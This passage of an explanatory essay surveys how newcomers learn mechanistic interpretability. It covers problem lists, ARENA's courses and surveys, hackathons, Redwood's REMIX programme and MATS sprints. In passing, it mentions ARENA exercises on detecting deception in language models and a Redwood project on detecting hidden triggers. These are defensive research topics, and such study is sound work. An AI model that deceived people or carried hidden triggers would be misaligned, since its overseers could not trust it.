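where $x$ is a possible carry and $k$ is a whole number. Setting $k$ to 50, 20, 10 and 1 gives periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, the four that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. It would be easy to conclude that the list led to the paper. But they credit the idea to Nanda's earlier research on modular addition, which is also where his hint came from, so they could have reached the same place without ever seeing the list. Nor is the paper an example of a beginner working alone, since Tegmark is a professor at MIT.

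Work on five-digit addition in toy models has a longer history. Nanda and his co-authors had noticed that a small model trained on this task learned each digit of the answer in a separate sudden jump, and one of the B problems is to explain why. Quirke's *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* started from the same observation and proposed a hypothesis about the model's internal structure, along with tests that could confirm or refute it. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) then gave a full account of a one-layer model, which handles the digits in parallel and uses different methods for different positions. The paper also identified and explained a rare kind of sum on which the model does badly. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), a follow-up that Quirke also worked on, gives the example of 77778 + 22222,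 which is hard because a single carry has to pass through every digit to reach 100000.

A B problem thus became a series of papers, as Nanda had hoped. It is less clear whether the list caused this, because the list repeats a puzzle from the research paper in which Nanda and his co-authors reported the jumps, and Quirke cites that paper. Quirke and Barez were also both at Apart Research, which runs interpretability hackathons, so Quirke had more support than a published list alone provides.

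Some smaller projects are clearly linked to the list. A hackathon team studied how GPT-2 Small continues sequences such as "1 2 3 4" or "January, February, March", and in its report it gave the problem's number on Nanda's list and linked to the spreadsheet. The team found that these tasks share components, including an attention head that seems to produce the next item in a sequence. The entry in the Coda table describes the work as "rushed and crude".

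The other clear case comes from a master's student in AI who was working through the list and studied a version of the pronoun problem. In "Alice gave Bob the book because ___ was kind", GPT-2 Small gives "she" a slightly higher probability than "he". The student found five of the model's 144 attention heads whose removal made "he" more likely instead. The same heads did not drive the choice when the sentence stated someone's gender outright, as in "Alex, who is female, gave Jordan the book because". The reversal was small, since the gap between the logits went from +0.107 to −0.038, and a gap of 0.107 makes "she" only about 11 per cent more likely than "he". Still, the student turned an entry on the list into a definite question and ran a sensible control.

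Chris Mathwin had worked on pronouns earlier, and Bailey's spreadsheet links to the resulting report on a "preliminary circuit". But Nanda thanks Mathwin for feedback in the list, so Mathwin was hardly a stranger who came across it.

The clearest cases of the list prompting research are therefore small projects by students and hackathon teams, while the best-known results have other plausible origins. The list can still be useful without leading to papers, and Nanda told readers to be happy if all they did was learn a lot. But the published papers are weak evidence that a list alone is enough for a newcomer to produce one.

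### Later lists for different readers

Apollo Research's interpretability team published its 2024 list because it had finished some projects and had more ideas for the next ones than it could pursue. The problems are therefore ones that working researchers wanted to do themselves. They have no difficulty ratings, so a beginner has to guess whether a problem would take a week or a year. But almost every idea is listed with the first name of the person who proposed it, and the team invited readers to get in touch. A newcomer might gain more from talking to that person than from the idea itself.

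The ideas vary widely in size. One is to find and label every feature in AlexNet, the image model that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and map the connections between them. Another is to check whether sparse autoencoders learn pairs of features that point in opposite directions. This is a good first problem because anyone with a trained autoencoder can answer it by comparing the directions of its features.

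It was so well defined that a commenter answered much of it under the post. The commenter had an autoencoder with about 256,000 features, trained on GPT-4, and found only 286 that had a near-opposite. The same person pointed out that a published paper already dealt with another idea on the list, about the best way to initialise an autoencoder. Experts can finish small, precise problems very quickly once they see them, so a newcomer who picks one should search the comments and recent papers first. (A newcomer who only wants practice can do the problem anyway and compare answers.)

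The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues is mainly for established researchers. Many of its problems, such as how to break a network down into the right parts, could occupy a research group for years. A beginner could still use it to decide which area to work in.

Nanda said in 2024 that he hoped to make a second version of his own list one day. He has since attached suggested problems to the applications for his MATS stream, including those in 2025 and 2026. These problems have to be small enough for applicants to produce something in a short time, and he can replace them whenever he opens a new round. However, they reflect what one mentor wants to see from applicants, which may differ from what would be most useful to someone not planning to apply.

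### Why lists go out of date

Problems on these lists mostly go stale for reasons other than being solved. Sparse autoencoders made Nanda's list out of date within 19 months, and half of Apollo Research's list (23 of 46 ideas) is in its section on sparse autoencoders and related methods. The rationale for sparse autoencoders is now in dispute, so a newcomer choosing from that section in 2026 would first need to find out whether anyone still wanted the answer.

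Tools and models change even faster. Three of Nanda's problems involve a model that the organisation CarperAI had not yet released when he wrote them, and in several others he suggests using GPT-3 as an assistant. Many of the easiest problems depend on Neuroscope, but Nanda was soon telling people that OpenAI had built a better tool. Many of the problems also assume that fully reverse engineering a component is worth doing for its own sake, an aim that has since lost favour.

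The details that make a problem easy to start often also make it go out of date. Copying Redwood's code for the indirect-object circuit was a good first project in 2022 because the model, the method and the published answer were all available. For the same reason, an AI model can now reproduce much of that answer from memory. The question of how to break a network into the right parts doesn't depend on a particular tool, so it may stay open for decades, but it doesn't give a beginner a concrete first task.

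Toy tasks partly avoid this, because the beginner trains the model and the right answers never change. Finding the larger of two numbers is one of the simplest problems on Nanda's list. By July 2023, Bailey's spreadsheet linked to an attempt to formalise an explanation for a longer version of the task, finding the largest number in a list. The attempt used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A year later, a MATS mentor commenting on the ideas from Apollo Research proposed the same task for studying why features in sparse autoencoders split into narrower ones as the autoencoder grows. The mentor expected a MATS scholar to test this within a month or two.

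## What do the tutorials and coding courses teach, and how much do people learn?

Even the easiest problems on Nanda's list mostly require the ability to train a small transformer or look inside an existing one. Coding courses teach those skills, and the main one for interpretability is ARENA, whose exercises are free online.

### From MLAB to ARENA

According to O'Rourke and McDougall's *ARENA 2.0*, ARENA's 2023 curriculum drew on two earlier courses, Redwood's MLAB and a deep learning curriculum by the AI researcher Jacob Hilton. It also drew on feedback from ARENA's first run, which had only five full-time participants.

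People can work through Hilton's curriculum by themselves. Its interpretability topic includes an exercise on finding the induction heads in GPT-2. One learner, who published a solution as *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, needed about eight hours. Most of that time went to material on the same subject from ARENA, a newer course, partly because ARENA supplies helper functions.

Most of ARENA's first chapter is based on MLAB's exercises, according to *How ARENA course material gets made* by Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder. McDougall attended a talk on the indirect-object circuit at MLAB's second run and later wrote ARENA's exercises on that circuit. Several of ARENA's interpretability sections build on Nanda's tutorial notebooks. ARENA also kept MLAB's emphasis on writing code rather than reading about it.

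The London course runs full-time for five weeks. It starts with an optional week on neural networks, followed by a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and evaluations of language models. Participants spend the last week on a project of their own. On a normal day they hear a lecture in the morning and then work in pairs through a notebook, a document that mixes explanations with runnable code. Anyone who gets stuck can call a teaching assistant through Slack.

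Far more people apply to ARENA than it can take, and it says this is why it publishes resources for everyone else. Its exercise site had received more than 2,800 visitors by the time O'Rourke and McDougall wrote about the 2023 course.

### What the interpretability chapter covers

Learners begin by writing a transformer like GPT-2 from scratch, training it and generating text with it. They then learn to use TransformerLens and look for induction heads. Someone studying alone could reasonably stop there and choose what to do next. BlueDot's *Unit 2* covers the same two subjects in its main resources and makes the indirect-object circuit optional.

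The exercises on that circuit have learners reproduce the published analysis of how GPT-2 Small picks "Mary" over "John". The next set, on superposition, uses a toy model that has to store more features than it has dimensions. One task is to calculate how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $W_i$ is the vector the model uses to store feature $i$, $\hat{W}_i$ is that vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. If two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, each scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Five features spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions score 2/5 each. McDougall started from an Anthropic notebook that had this calculation inside a plotting function, where few readers would have noticed it. He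 took it out and made it an exercise.

Learners then train sparse autoencoders on the toy model. This is a sensible place to start because they know which features the toy model stores and can check whether the autoencoder finds them. After that they explore an autoencoder trained on a real language model.

McDougall added a lot of material in early 2026, which he describes in *New ARENA material*. One new set of exercises covers linear probes, which were already on the syllabus. Learners reproduce a paper that found a simple geometric pattern in how language models represent true and false statements, and then Apollo Research's work on detecting deception. Another set covers activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A third covers attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a particular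 prompt. Learners code an attribution graph themselves before using the standard library for it.

### One exercise, step by step

The indirect-object exercises include path patching, which measures a component's effect on the output along one route at a time. Ordinary activation patching shows that a component matters, but not how its influence reaches the output. For example, a head might raise the logit for "Mary" directly, or it might pass information to a later head that does so.

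While reproducing the paper, McDougall found that path patching came in many versions, some quite complicated. He therefore based the first exercise on the simplest version, which measures a head's direct effect on the final residual stream. The learner has to write a function that does roughly the following.

1. Run GPT-2 Small on the original sentence and on a version with different names, and save the activations from both.
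2. Run the original sentence again, but replace one head's output with its output from the altered sentence. Hold every other attention head at its original output.
3. Compare the logits for "Mary" and "John" before and after the change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Mary" leads "John" by 3.5 and the lead falls to 2.0, so the head's direct effect is 1.5. A learner who forgets to hold the other heads fixed might see the lead fall only to 3.0, because later heads can compensate. The measured effect would then be 0.5, a third of the direct effect, and the plot might still look normal.

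Sections of ARENA's notebooks open with a few learning objectives and explain the idea being taught. Each function comes with a description of what it should do and tests that show the expected behaviour. When McDougall got stuck writing his own version, he often turned the problem into a hint. The solutions have detailed comments, so a learner who gives up can still find out how the code works. McDougall also tries to end each section with a plot or model-generated text, so that learners finish with a result rather than just a passed test.

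This help removes some of the hardest parts of research. Someone else has chosen the model, the sentences and the method, and has split the work into manageable functions. The learner never has to decide what to try next, which is where Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck. Some of the 2026 exercises go a little further. In one, learners have to work out why a steering experiment failed.

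### Monthly problems

In 2023 McDougall began setting monthly problems to go with the interpretability chapter. In each, participants had to work out how a small trained transformer does its task. The model for October 2023, described in *Mech Interp Challenge*, sorts lists of numbers. Given 11, 2, 5, 0, 3, 9 and a separator, for example, it has to produce 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 11 one number at a time. It has one layer with two attention heads and no feed-forward blocks.

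A solver might guess that, at each step, a head attends to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last one produced, and copies it. The solver would then have to check whether the weights do this. McDougall wanted solutions to describe what the heads do and provide evidence, for example from patching. He meant the problems as practice and didn't expect them to lead to new findings.

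These problems fall between exercises and research. Nobody splits the work into functions or provides tests, so solvers have to choose their own experiments. But unlike researchers, they know that the model is small and does its task almost perfectly, and that McDougall will publish a solution.

Bau Lab, David Bau's research group, revived the format in 2026 with *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which credits McDougall's problems as its inspiration. Its April puzzle, *Max of List* (2026), resembles the problem on Nanda's list about finding the larger of two numbers. The easier version uses single digits and a model with one attention layer. In the harder version, the model reads each number from 0 to 99 as two separate digits, so it has to combine them before comparing the numbers.

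Another puzzle used a model that counts how many different symbols appear in a sequence of ten. One solver's write-up, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, argues that the model divides the symbols into four groups, each handled by its own attention head. To test this, the solver replaced one head's output with its average. Accuracy fell to 0 per cent on sequences containing symbols from that head's group and stayed at 100 per cent on sequences without them. The size of the errors also fit the explanation, since the count was about two too low when a sequence contained two different symbols from the group. This is strong evidence that each head counts its own group, and the solver had to devise the experiment without guidance from a notebook.

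### How much participants think they learned

Most of the evidence about learning comes from ARENA's surveys of its participants, before the first day and on the last. They rate their skills from 1, a complete beginner, to 10, a complete expert. They also estimate how long it would have taken them to learn the material equally well alone. The questions about interpretability match across four cohorts:

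| Cohort | People | Interpretability overall | Identifying circuits | Weeks alone, all taught material | Weeks alone, interpretability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0, spring 2025 | 28 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 4.0 → 8.0 | 9.3 | 3.1 |
| ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 4.2 → 7.9 | 10.8 | 3.5 |
| ARENA 7.0, January 2026 | 29 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.2 → 8.7 | 9.4 | 3.2 |
| ARENA 8.0, May to June 2026 | 26 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 4.3 → 7.9 | 9.6 | 2.4 |

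(For ARENA 8.0, the final score for interpretability overall appears as 6.4 in one place and 6.3 in another.)

In every cohort, people started just below 4 and finished between 6 and 7, and their confidence in identifying circuits rose by more. That makes sense, because they had just spent days on circuit exercises, and a week was also long enough for them to see how much else there was to learn. In the 2026 summer cohort, confidence in building a one-layer transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of the 26 people finished at 10.

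The 9.6-week figure is the sum of participants' estimates of how long they would have needed to learn the material from the four taught weeks alone. It leaves out the project week, so the fair comparison is with four weeks of teaching, not five. By these estimates, participants learned a little over twice as fast as they would have on their own. They thought the course had saved them almost no time on evaluations, estimating that the one week of material would have taken them 1.3 weeks.

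The estimate for just the interpretability material fell from 3.2 weeks to 2.4 between the two 2026 cohorts. Better AI assistants may have made it easier to study independently. Or the summer cohort may have learned less of the material, which would lower the estimate because participants were asked how long it would take to reach the same level. Some participants reported that they and others had got only about halfway through the interpretability exercises.

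### Why the scores are hard to trust

Self-ratings depend on what people think the scale means, and a good course changes that. Someone might rate themselves 4 at the start, learn enough to see that they should have said 2, and finish at 6. The survey would record a gain of two points, but by their new standard they gained four. Some participants in autumn 2025 thought this had happened to them.

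ARENA responded by asking the next two cohorts how accurate their first scores had been. In January 2026, about equal numbers thought they had scored themselves too high, too low and about right. Most of the summer cohort thought their scores were broadly accurate, but a significant minority said they had scored themselves too low and two said too high. If the starting scores were too low, the real gain was smaller than ARENA's figures suggest. There is no simple correction, because participants erred in both directions.

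Enthusiasm may also raise participants' self-ratings. The January 2026 cohort, which finished with the highest self-ratings for interpretability, also enjoyed the course most, at 9.7 out of 10. They may have learned more, or they may have rated themselves generously because they had enjoyed the month. A survey on the last day also doesn't measure how much participants remember six months later.

A skills test would settle much of this. ARENA gives applicants a coding test before it admits them, but its reports on these cohorts include no matching test at the end. It could give participants an unfamiliar toy model on the first and last days and have someone else mark their explanations. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall already wanted to measure learning by something other than self-reports and to judge the final projects on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and code. The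 2025 and 2026 results still come mainly from surveys.

The projects provide some evidence that doesn't depend on ratings. In 2023 one participant or team studied how information moves through a language model on long prompts, and another looked for directions representing truth in GPT-2 XL. O'Rourke and McDougall wrote that the projects far exceeded their expectations and that several people kept working on their projects long after the course ended. But they listed only the projects that had impressed them most, and some of those had outside mentors, so the average participant's ability remains unclear.

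### A smaller share of a broader course

Interpretability has lost time to other subjects in ARENA's curriculum. In 2023 it took up 8 of the 24 taught days, or a third. By the September 2024 run, it had one week, and evaluating language models had another. In 2026 it still had one week, a quarter of the taught time.

O'Rourke and McDougall had decided that the ARENA course was unbalanced. They had good reasons for teaching so much interpretability, including quick feedback and modest computing needs, but they thought it was popular among new researchers partly because programmes like theirs had produced so much teaching material.

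The interpretability week has become rarer and more crowded. The summer 2026 course added activation oracles and attribution graphs to the syllabus, which may help explain why some participants finished only half the exercises. Some of the autumn 2025 cohort had already wanted two weeks on interpretability, but one participant in 2026 asked whether it should get less emphasis now that industry priorities were shifting.

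The timetable slightly understates how much interpretability ARENA teaches, because the 2026 expansion also included a chapter called "Alignment Science". It has five sets of exercises, each taking one or two days, and several use interpretability methods. In one, learners find directions that correspond to a model's personality traits and steer the model along them. In another, they remove a step from a model's written reasoning, have the model generate it again, and see whether the answer changes. They then study the model's attention patterns to see which steps it relied on. These exercises are closer to what many interpretability researchers now do than studying another circuit in GPT-2 Small would be.

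### How long to study before starting research

One ARENA 8.0 participant thought the course's main benefit was that "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone. A reader from outside the course, who commented on McDougall's 2026 announcement, had started the material, stalled and taken a long break, which lends some anecdotal support to these accounts.

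If many people stall, the estimate of 9.6 weeks understates how useful the course is, because it assumes that they would have finished. Company seems to matter too. When ARENA asked what people had gained most from the summer 2026 course, 18 of the 39 things they mentioned were skills or knowledge and 12 were personal connections. Participants disagreed more about working in pairs than about any other part of the programme. These participants chose to spend five weeks in a shared office, so they probably value structure and company more than the average person studying at home.

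Nanda's one-month cap on learning the basics addresses the opposite problem, that people spend too long preparing. He sees newcomers, especially academics, read papers for months before writing any code. He wants them to move on even though they won't feel ready, and to fill gaps as they come up.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Nanda recommends ARENA's transformer exercises, and 6 of the 15 people in one of his MATS cohorts ranked ARENA's material among their three most helpful resources. The latest cohort estimated 2.4 weeks for interpretability, which at 40 hours a week is just under 100 hours, about half of Nanda's 200-hour limit. The full curriculum would take nearly 400 hours. His advice is therefore a good reason not to work through all of ARENA alone before starting interpretability research, but it isn't a reason to skip the interpretability chapter.

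Participants in London start a project after four weeks, whether or not they feel ready, and the summer 2026 course also included a hackathon. Six of the 26 would have liked a longer programme, mostly to review what they had learned, and several people suggested more time for projects. Nanda would presumably support more project time more readily than a longer programme for review.

AI assistants let learners cover more in the month, but they also make it easier to finish exercises without learning much. McDougall used to tell people to complete the exercises without AI help. He now leans towards recommending that more people use it to cover the material faster and choose which exercises to do properly. He thinks the course still has advantages over giving a paper to a coding agent, including code that he has checked and exercises on how this kind of research can fail. But a learner who has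 an assistant fill in every function can pass all the tests without understanding path patching. Nanda doesn't mind if learners look things up or get a lot of help with the code, as long as they can correctly explain the core of each technique to someone else.

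## What happens in a hackathon or research sprint?

Unlike people taking a course, participants in a hackathon or research sprint usually choose their own question and experiments, and they write up whatever they have when time runs out. Well-documented examples in interpretability include Apart Research's weekend hackathons, a month-long programme that Redwood Research ran in the winter of 2022–23, and the five-week exploration phase of Nanda's MATS stream.

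### A weekend with Apart Research

Apart Research, an AI safety non-profit, also calls its hackathons Alignment Jams. The first on interpretability took place in late 2022, online and at sites in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta. The organisers handed out starter code, and Nanda gave a 90-minute introduction to interpreting transformers with an early version of TransformerLens. According to *Results from the interpretability hackathon*, by Nanda and Apart's Esben Kran, 147 people signed up and about 70 of them submitted 25 projects. Participants rated the projects on five criteria, and then Kran and Nanda chose four winners. The prizes totalled $2,200.

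One winning team looked for flaws in ROME, a published method for changing a single fact that a language model has learned. When Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Oscar Persson and Jochem Hölscher used it to make a model place the Louvre in Rome, the model also completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". ROME's developers had a measure for such side effects, but it did not detect this problem, so the team proposed a stricter one.

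Another team studied the heads that take over when someone disables part of the indirect-object circuit. These backups took over no matter how the team disabled the original heads, and they had backups of their own.

Alex Foote won with a program that makes maximum activating examples easier to read. It deletes words from a passage for as long as the neuron keeps responding, then swaps the remaining words for likely alternatives to see which ones matter. Nanda loved the idea but spotted a mistake. A model like GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so a neuron's activation at the fifth token can't depend on the sixth. Changing anything after the token with the strongest response therefore reveals nothing, and Nanda called that part of the method "totally meaningless". A mentor would probably have pointed this out on the first day.

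The fourth winning team trained a network to play Connect Four and searched it for concepts that human players use. Nanda didn't think they had made much progress, but he found the idea original and promising, so the judges evidently rewarded good ideas as well as results.

Twenty-eight people answered a survey afterwards. Their average estimate of the chance that they would work on interpretability had risen from 52.5 to 60 per cent. The change was modest, and the respondents were already leaning towards the field and may have included the most enthusiastic participants.

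By November 2025, Apart Research had run 45 hackathons on various subjects, which drew more than 5,000 participants and produced 485 research reports. The average was about 11 reports per event, so the first interpretability weekend was a large one.

### The "an" neuron

Kran's list *Alignment Jam* collects posts that came out of these weekends. One of the better-known results in it is about a single neuron in GPT-2 Large, which Joseph Miller and Clement Neo found for their winning entry in a later Apart event, the Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon.

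They started by asking how GPT-2 predicts "an" rather than "a", since the choice depends on a word the model hasn't produced yet. Even finding a sentence to study was difficult. They gave up on GPT-2 Small, moved to GPT-2 Large, and eventually found a prompt that made "an" the most likely next token, at 64 per cent. The prompt mentions picking a pear from a pear tree and then continues "I climbed up the apple tree and picked".

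Next they used activation patching. Changing "apple" to "lemon" makes the model prefer "a", so they copied activations from the apple run into the lemon run, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the preference for "an" came back. If $d$ is the logit for "an" minus the logit for "a", the usual measure is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{lemon}}}{d_{\text{apple}} - d_{\text{lemon}}}$$

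If $d$ were 2 for the apple sentence, −2 for the lemon sentence and 0 after patching (invented numbers), the recovery would be 2/4, or 50 per cent. Copying the whole feed-forward block in layer 31 recovered 49 per cent. Miller and Neo then copied the neurons in that block one by one, and neuron 892 alone recovered 50 per cent, so the rest of the block had made no net contribution.

So far the result covered only one pair of sentences, so they ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more strongly the neuron responded, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. A prompt had been so hard to find because the model rarely ranks "an" first. The text contained "an" about 12,000 times, but it was the top prediction only 1,500 times.

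The weights told the same story. Direct logit attribution also works for a single neuron. One with activation $m$ and output weights $w$ changes the logit of token $t$ by

$$\Delta_t = m\,(w \cdot u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the final matrix's vector for that token. For neuron 892, $w \cdot u_t$ is larger for "an" than for any other token. The neuron more or less adds "an" to the running total.

Miller and Neo next looked for neurons tied to other tokens. Their first candidate, for "though", also promoted "however". They then searched for pairs in which the neuron and the token were connected mainly to each other. The five best pairs all showed a strong relationship between the neuron's activation and the model's predictions, although Miller and Neo said they didn't know whether the method worked in general.

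This is good evidence about the neuron, because an intervention, a large sample of text and the weights all support the same conclusion. It is weaker evidence of what two people can do in a weekend, because the public version extends the hackathon entry and doesn't separate the weekend's experiments from the later ones. It also had comments from Nanda and from Fazl Barez, whom Apart thanked for helping with its first interpretability event.

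It also leaves the original question mostly unanswered. Before neuron 892 can promote "an", an earlier part of the model has to predict that "apple" is probably coming. The patching results suggested that information about the apple reaches the end of the sentence around layer 26, but Miller and Neo did not pursue this.

### REMIX, an experiment in numbers

Redwood Research wanted to find out whether a large group could explain the behaviours of small models in parallel. In *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) invited people to Berkeley for at least a month, mostly in December and January, and expected to accept 30 to 50. Redwood offered pay, housing and travel. Applicants needed Python and linear algebra but no experience of interpretability. Redwood especially wanted people who had done experimental science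 in any field, including economics and biology.

The plan for the first week resembled a compressed course. On Monday, participants would learn to read and change activations with Redwood's software. They would reproduce results about induction heads on Tuesday and test an explanation of them on Wednesday. On Thursday they would study a model that judged whether strings of brackets were balanced, and on Friday they would study the indirect-object circuit. After that, they would work in small groups, each trying to explain how a model, probably GPT-2 Small, did some task.

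Redwood thought it could now manage so many beginners because it had a common test for their explanations, called *causal scrubbing*. As Redwood describes it, the method works backwards from the model's output to find everything that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, then scrambles those things.

Suppose a group thinks an induction head uses only one fact about each earlier position: which token came just before it. The head should then work equally well if the researchers replace what it reads there with activations from a completely different text, as long as the preceding token is the same. The explanation passes if the model continues repeated phrases as well as before, but if the model gets worse, the explanation has left something out. The explanation determines which swaps to make, so a group can't simply choose tests it expects to pass. A pass doesn't prove the explanation,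 and Nadeau and colleagues wrote that the method could only reject hypotheses. They still expected it to make reviewing everyone's work much more efficient, and they planned to require it for all serious results.

This standard was hard to meet. One of the researchers behind the indirect-object circuit reported two such tests in a comment on *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small*. The scrambled model kept 50 per cent of the original logit difference in one test and 22 per cent in the other, with large variation between sentences. The analysis was among the best in the field, yet by this measure it explained at most about half the effect. REMIX participants were due to spend their first Friday reproducing parts of it.

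REMIX's results are less clear than how it worked. Redwood Research's page about the programme describes the findings Redwood hoped for but doesn't list any. Outside critics of Redwood, drawing on conversations about the programme, argued that many projects lacked adequate mentorship and failed in predictable ways.

Meanwhile, the organisers were losing confidence in the research. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that Shlegeris spent a week's break in December 2022 walking around the empty classroom and wondering whether mechanistic interpretability made sense. Greenblatt remembers that they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began. They felt that published papers had given them an exaggerated idea of how much researchers understood. For almost every practical use they considered, they could see an easier approach that didn't involve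 explaining the model in detail.

The REMIX organizers spent much of early 2023 looking for problems on which access to a model's internals would work better than simpler methods. In one project, on detecting hidden triggers in models, they eventually found that the simple methods did better. Their doubts were about the value of explanations of a model's internals, so REMIX is poor evidence either way on whether newcomers can produce them.

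### The work test for Nanda's stream

Nanda uses short research projects to decide whom to mentor. The first is a work test, in which applicants do a sample of the real job. In the round that closed on 29 August 2025, he asked them to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, with up to two more hours for a summary. General study beforehand didn't count towards the limit. Applicants could send existing work instead, but he held it to a higher standard.

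| Stage | Time | People |
|---|---|---|
| Application | About 12 hours, at most 20, plus 2 for the summary | Anyone |
| Preparation | 3 weeks, part-time and online | About 32 |
| Sprint | 2 weeks, full-time and online, in pairs | About 32 |
| Research phase | 12 weeks, full-time and in person | About 8 |

*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced another round with the same phase lengths and numbers of places. Applications closed on 23 December, and the exploration phase ran from 2 February to 6 March 2026.

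Ideally, Nanda learns something new from an application. He wants a clear hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and a write-up he can follow. He looks for technical skill and good choices about what to investigate, and he also values scepticism and truth-seeking. Applicants don't have to pick one of his suggested problems.

Applicants may use AI for anything, including the writing, and he strongly recommends that they do. He wants to know how well people will do research with the tools they would really use. For the August 2025 round, he supplied a file of papers, tutorials and code, about 600,000 tokens long, for applicants to load into a language model. They remain responsible for the quality, and he rejects documents that read like "LLM slop".

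Most of MATS has a stricter rule, and its *Summer 2026* page bans AI-written text from applications unless a form or work test permits it. For the winter 2027 cohort, applicants took a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who reached the empirical work test also took a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. Individual mentors could add their own tests later. Nanda's task takes far longer than the standard tests, but it also covers choosing a question and deciding when the evidence is good enough, which a coding test can't easily measure.

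Twelve hours is a lot to ask of applicants when most will be rejected. Nanda says he designed the task to be worth doing anyway. He reports that applicants often learn a lot, and that some unsuccessful ones enjoyed it so much that they decided on a research career. He presumably hears less from those who felt it wasted their time.

### Five weeks of exploration

People who pass receive a stipend for the exploration phase. They spend the first three weeks studying, attending talks and doing mini-projects together, largely as they see fit. Then they pair up for the two-week sprint. Selection for the research phase, in which fellows usually write a paper, depends mainly on the sprint results.

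About three-quarters of participants go no further with Nanda. He says the median participant rates the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Participants can only guess how valuable the alternative would have been, but the ratings suggest that most don't regret taking part.

Nanda says that in MATS 8.0, a 2025 cohort, five people who didn't continue with him found other MATS mentors through the exploration phase. He says he also helped eight to ten of those who didn't continue to write papers based on their sprints. If that cohort was the usual size, about 24 people didn't continue, so he helped roughly a third or more of them. Some people may be counted in both figures. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow who works for Nanda at Google DeepMind and has a MATS stream, now interviews sprint participants whom Nanda doesn't take, which gives them a more formal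 second chance.

Nanda concedes that the competition makes the phase very stressful for some people. Participants are generally kind and cooperative, he says, but they know their chances and have to find a partner among their competitors. They also get little supervision, since he supervises more than 30 of them alone. Most events are between 5 and 8 pm UK time, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia, and people with full-time jobs may struggle to find the time.

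### From a sprint to Gemma 9B

In a sprint project from the winter cohort before MATS 8.0, Caples, Nainani and colleagues tried to find circuits in Gemma 9B, a Google model with about 9 billion weights. They published an interim report, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, on 10 January 2025.

Earlier researchers had built circuits out of the features that sparse autoencoders find. Their method needed three autoencoders per layer, or 240 for an 80-layer model. Caples and colleagues used only four, placed on the residual stream about ten layers apart. Later layers can only use what is in the residual stream, so anything the model still needs must pass through each of those points.

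They also changed how to choose which features belong in the circuit. The usual approach estimates the importance of each feature separately and keeps those above a threshold. This can go wrong when features work together. If two features carry the same information, for example, removing either one may change little, and a researcher could end up discarding both. Caples and colleagues instead had a program search for a good combination. It gives each feature $i$ a setting $m_i$ and replaces the feature's activation $a_i$ with

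$$a_i' = m_i a_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{a}_i$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the feature's average at that position in the prompt. A setting of 1 keeps the feature, and 0 removes whatever was specific to this prompt. The program adjusts all the settings together, gradually forcing each one to 0 or 1, so that the remaining circuit behaves as much like the full model as possible while using few features. The score, called faithfulness, is the circuit's performance divided by the full model's.

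The new method needed fewer features than the older one to reach the same performance on every task tested. One circuit reached 95 per cent faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. The advantage was clearest on a programming task, where the older method never recovered much more than half of the model's performance.

In that task, the prompt is a Python dictionary of names and ages, followed by a request for one person's age. If the dictionary contains the name, Gemma should give the age. If not, it should predict "Traceback", the first word of Python's error message. The circuit relied heavily on features that detect repeated tokens. Gemma seemed to check only whether the requested name had appeared before, not whether it was in the right place.

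This explanation predicts a mistake. Caples and colleagues reversed the dictionary so that the ages became the keys and the names the values. Asking for "Ethan" should then cause an error, because Python looks up keys. But the name still appears twice, and Gemma gave a 66 per cent probability to "1", the first digit of Ethan's age, and only 8 per cent to "Traceback". The explanation had led them to a bug in a fairly large model. That is impressive for a project that began as a two-week sprint, although they showed only one such prompt.

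The method identifies the information Gemma needs, but not where the model computes it. It also works badly on indirect object identification. Each name needs its own feature at all four points just to pass through the model, so the circuit fills up with name features.

The project had advantages that most newcomers lack. McDougall, ARENA's founder, was a co-author, and the interim report includes work from after the sprint.

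### What a deadline rewards

The main benefit of more time is better testing. Foote worked for a weekend and didn't catch the mistake. Caples and colleagues had time, during and after their sprint, to compare two methods on several tasks and try to break the model. REMIX was long enough for Redwood to spend a week teaching everyone a common standard of evidence.

A deadline also affects which questions people ask. In the REMIX announcement, Shlegeris worried about "streetlight interpretability", meaning studying behaviours because they look easy to explain. He gave a model's choice between "is" and "was" as an example of a harder behaviour. In a preliminary attempt to explain it, Redwood found what looked like a huge number of small effects. Shlegeris guessed that this was more typical of language models than the indirect-object circuit.

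Miller and Neo happened to study how a model chooses between "a" and "an", a choice that depends heavily on one neuron, so they had a striking result to show. A team that picked the similar-looking choice between "is" and "was" would probably have spent the weekend finding dozens of components that each mattered slightly. Anyone who read only the winning entries could easily conclude that language models are full of neurons that each do one job.

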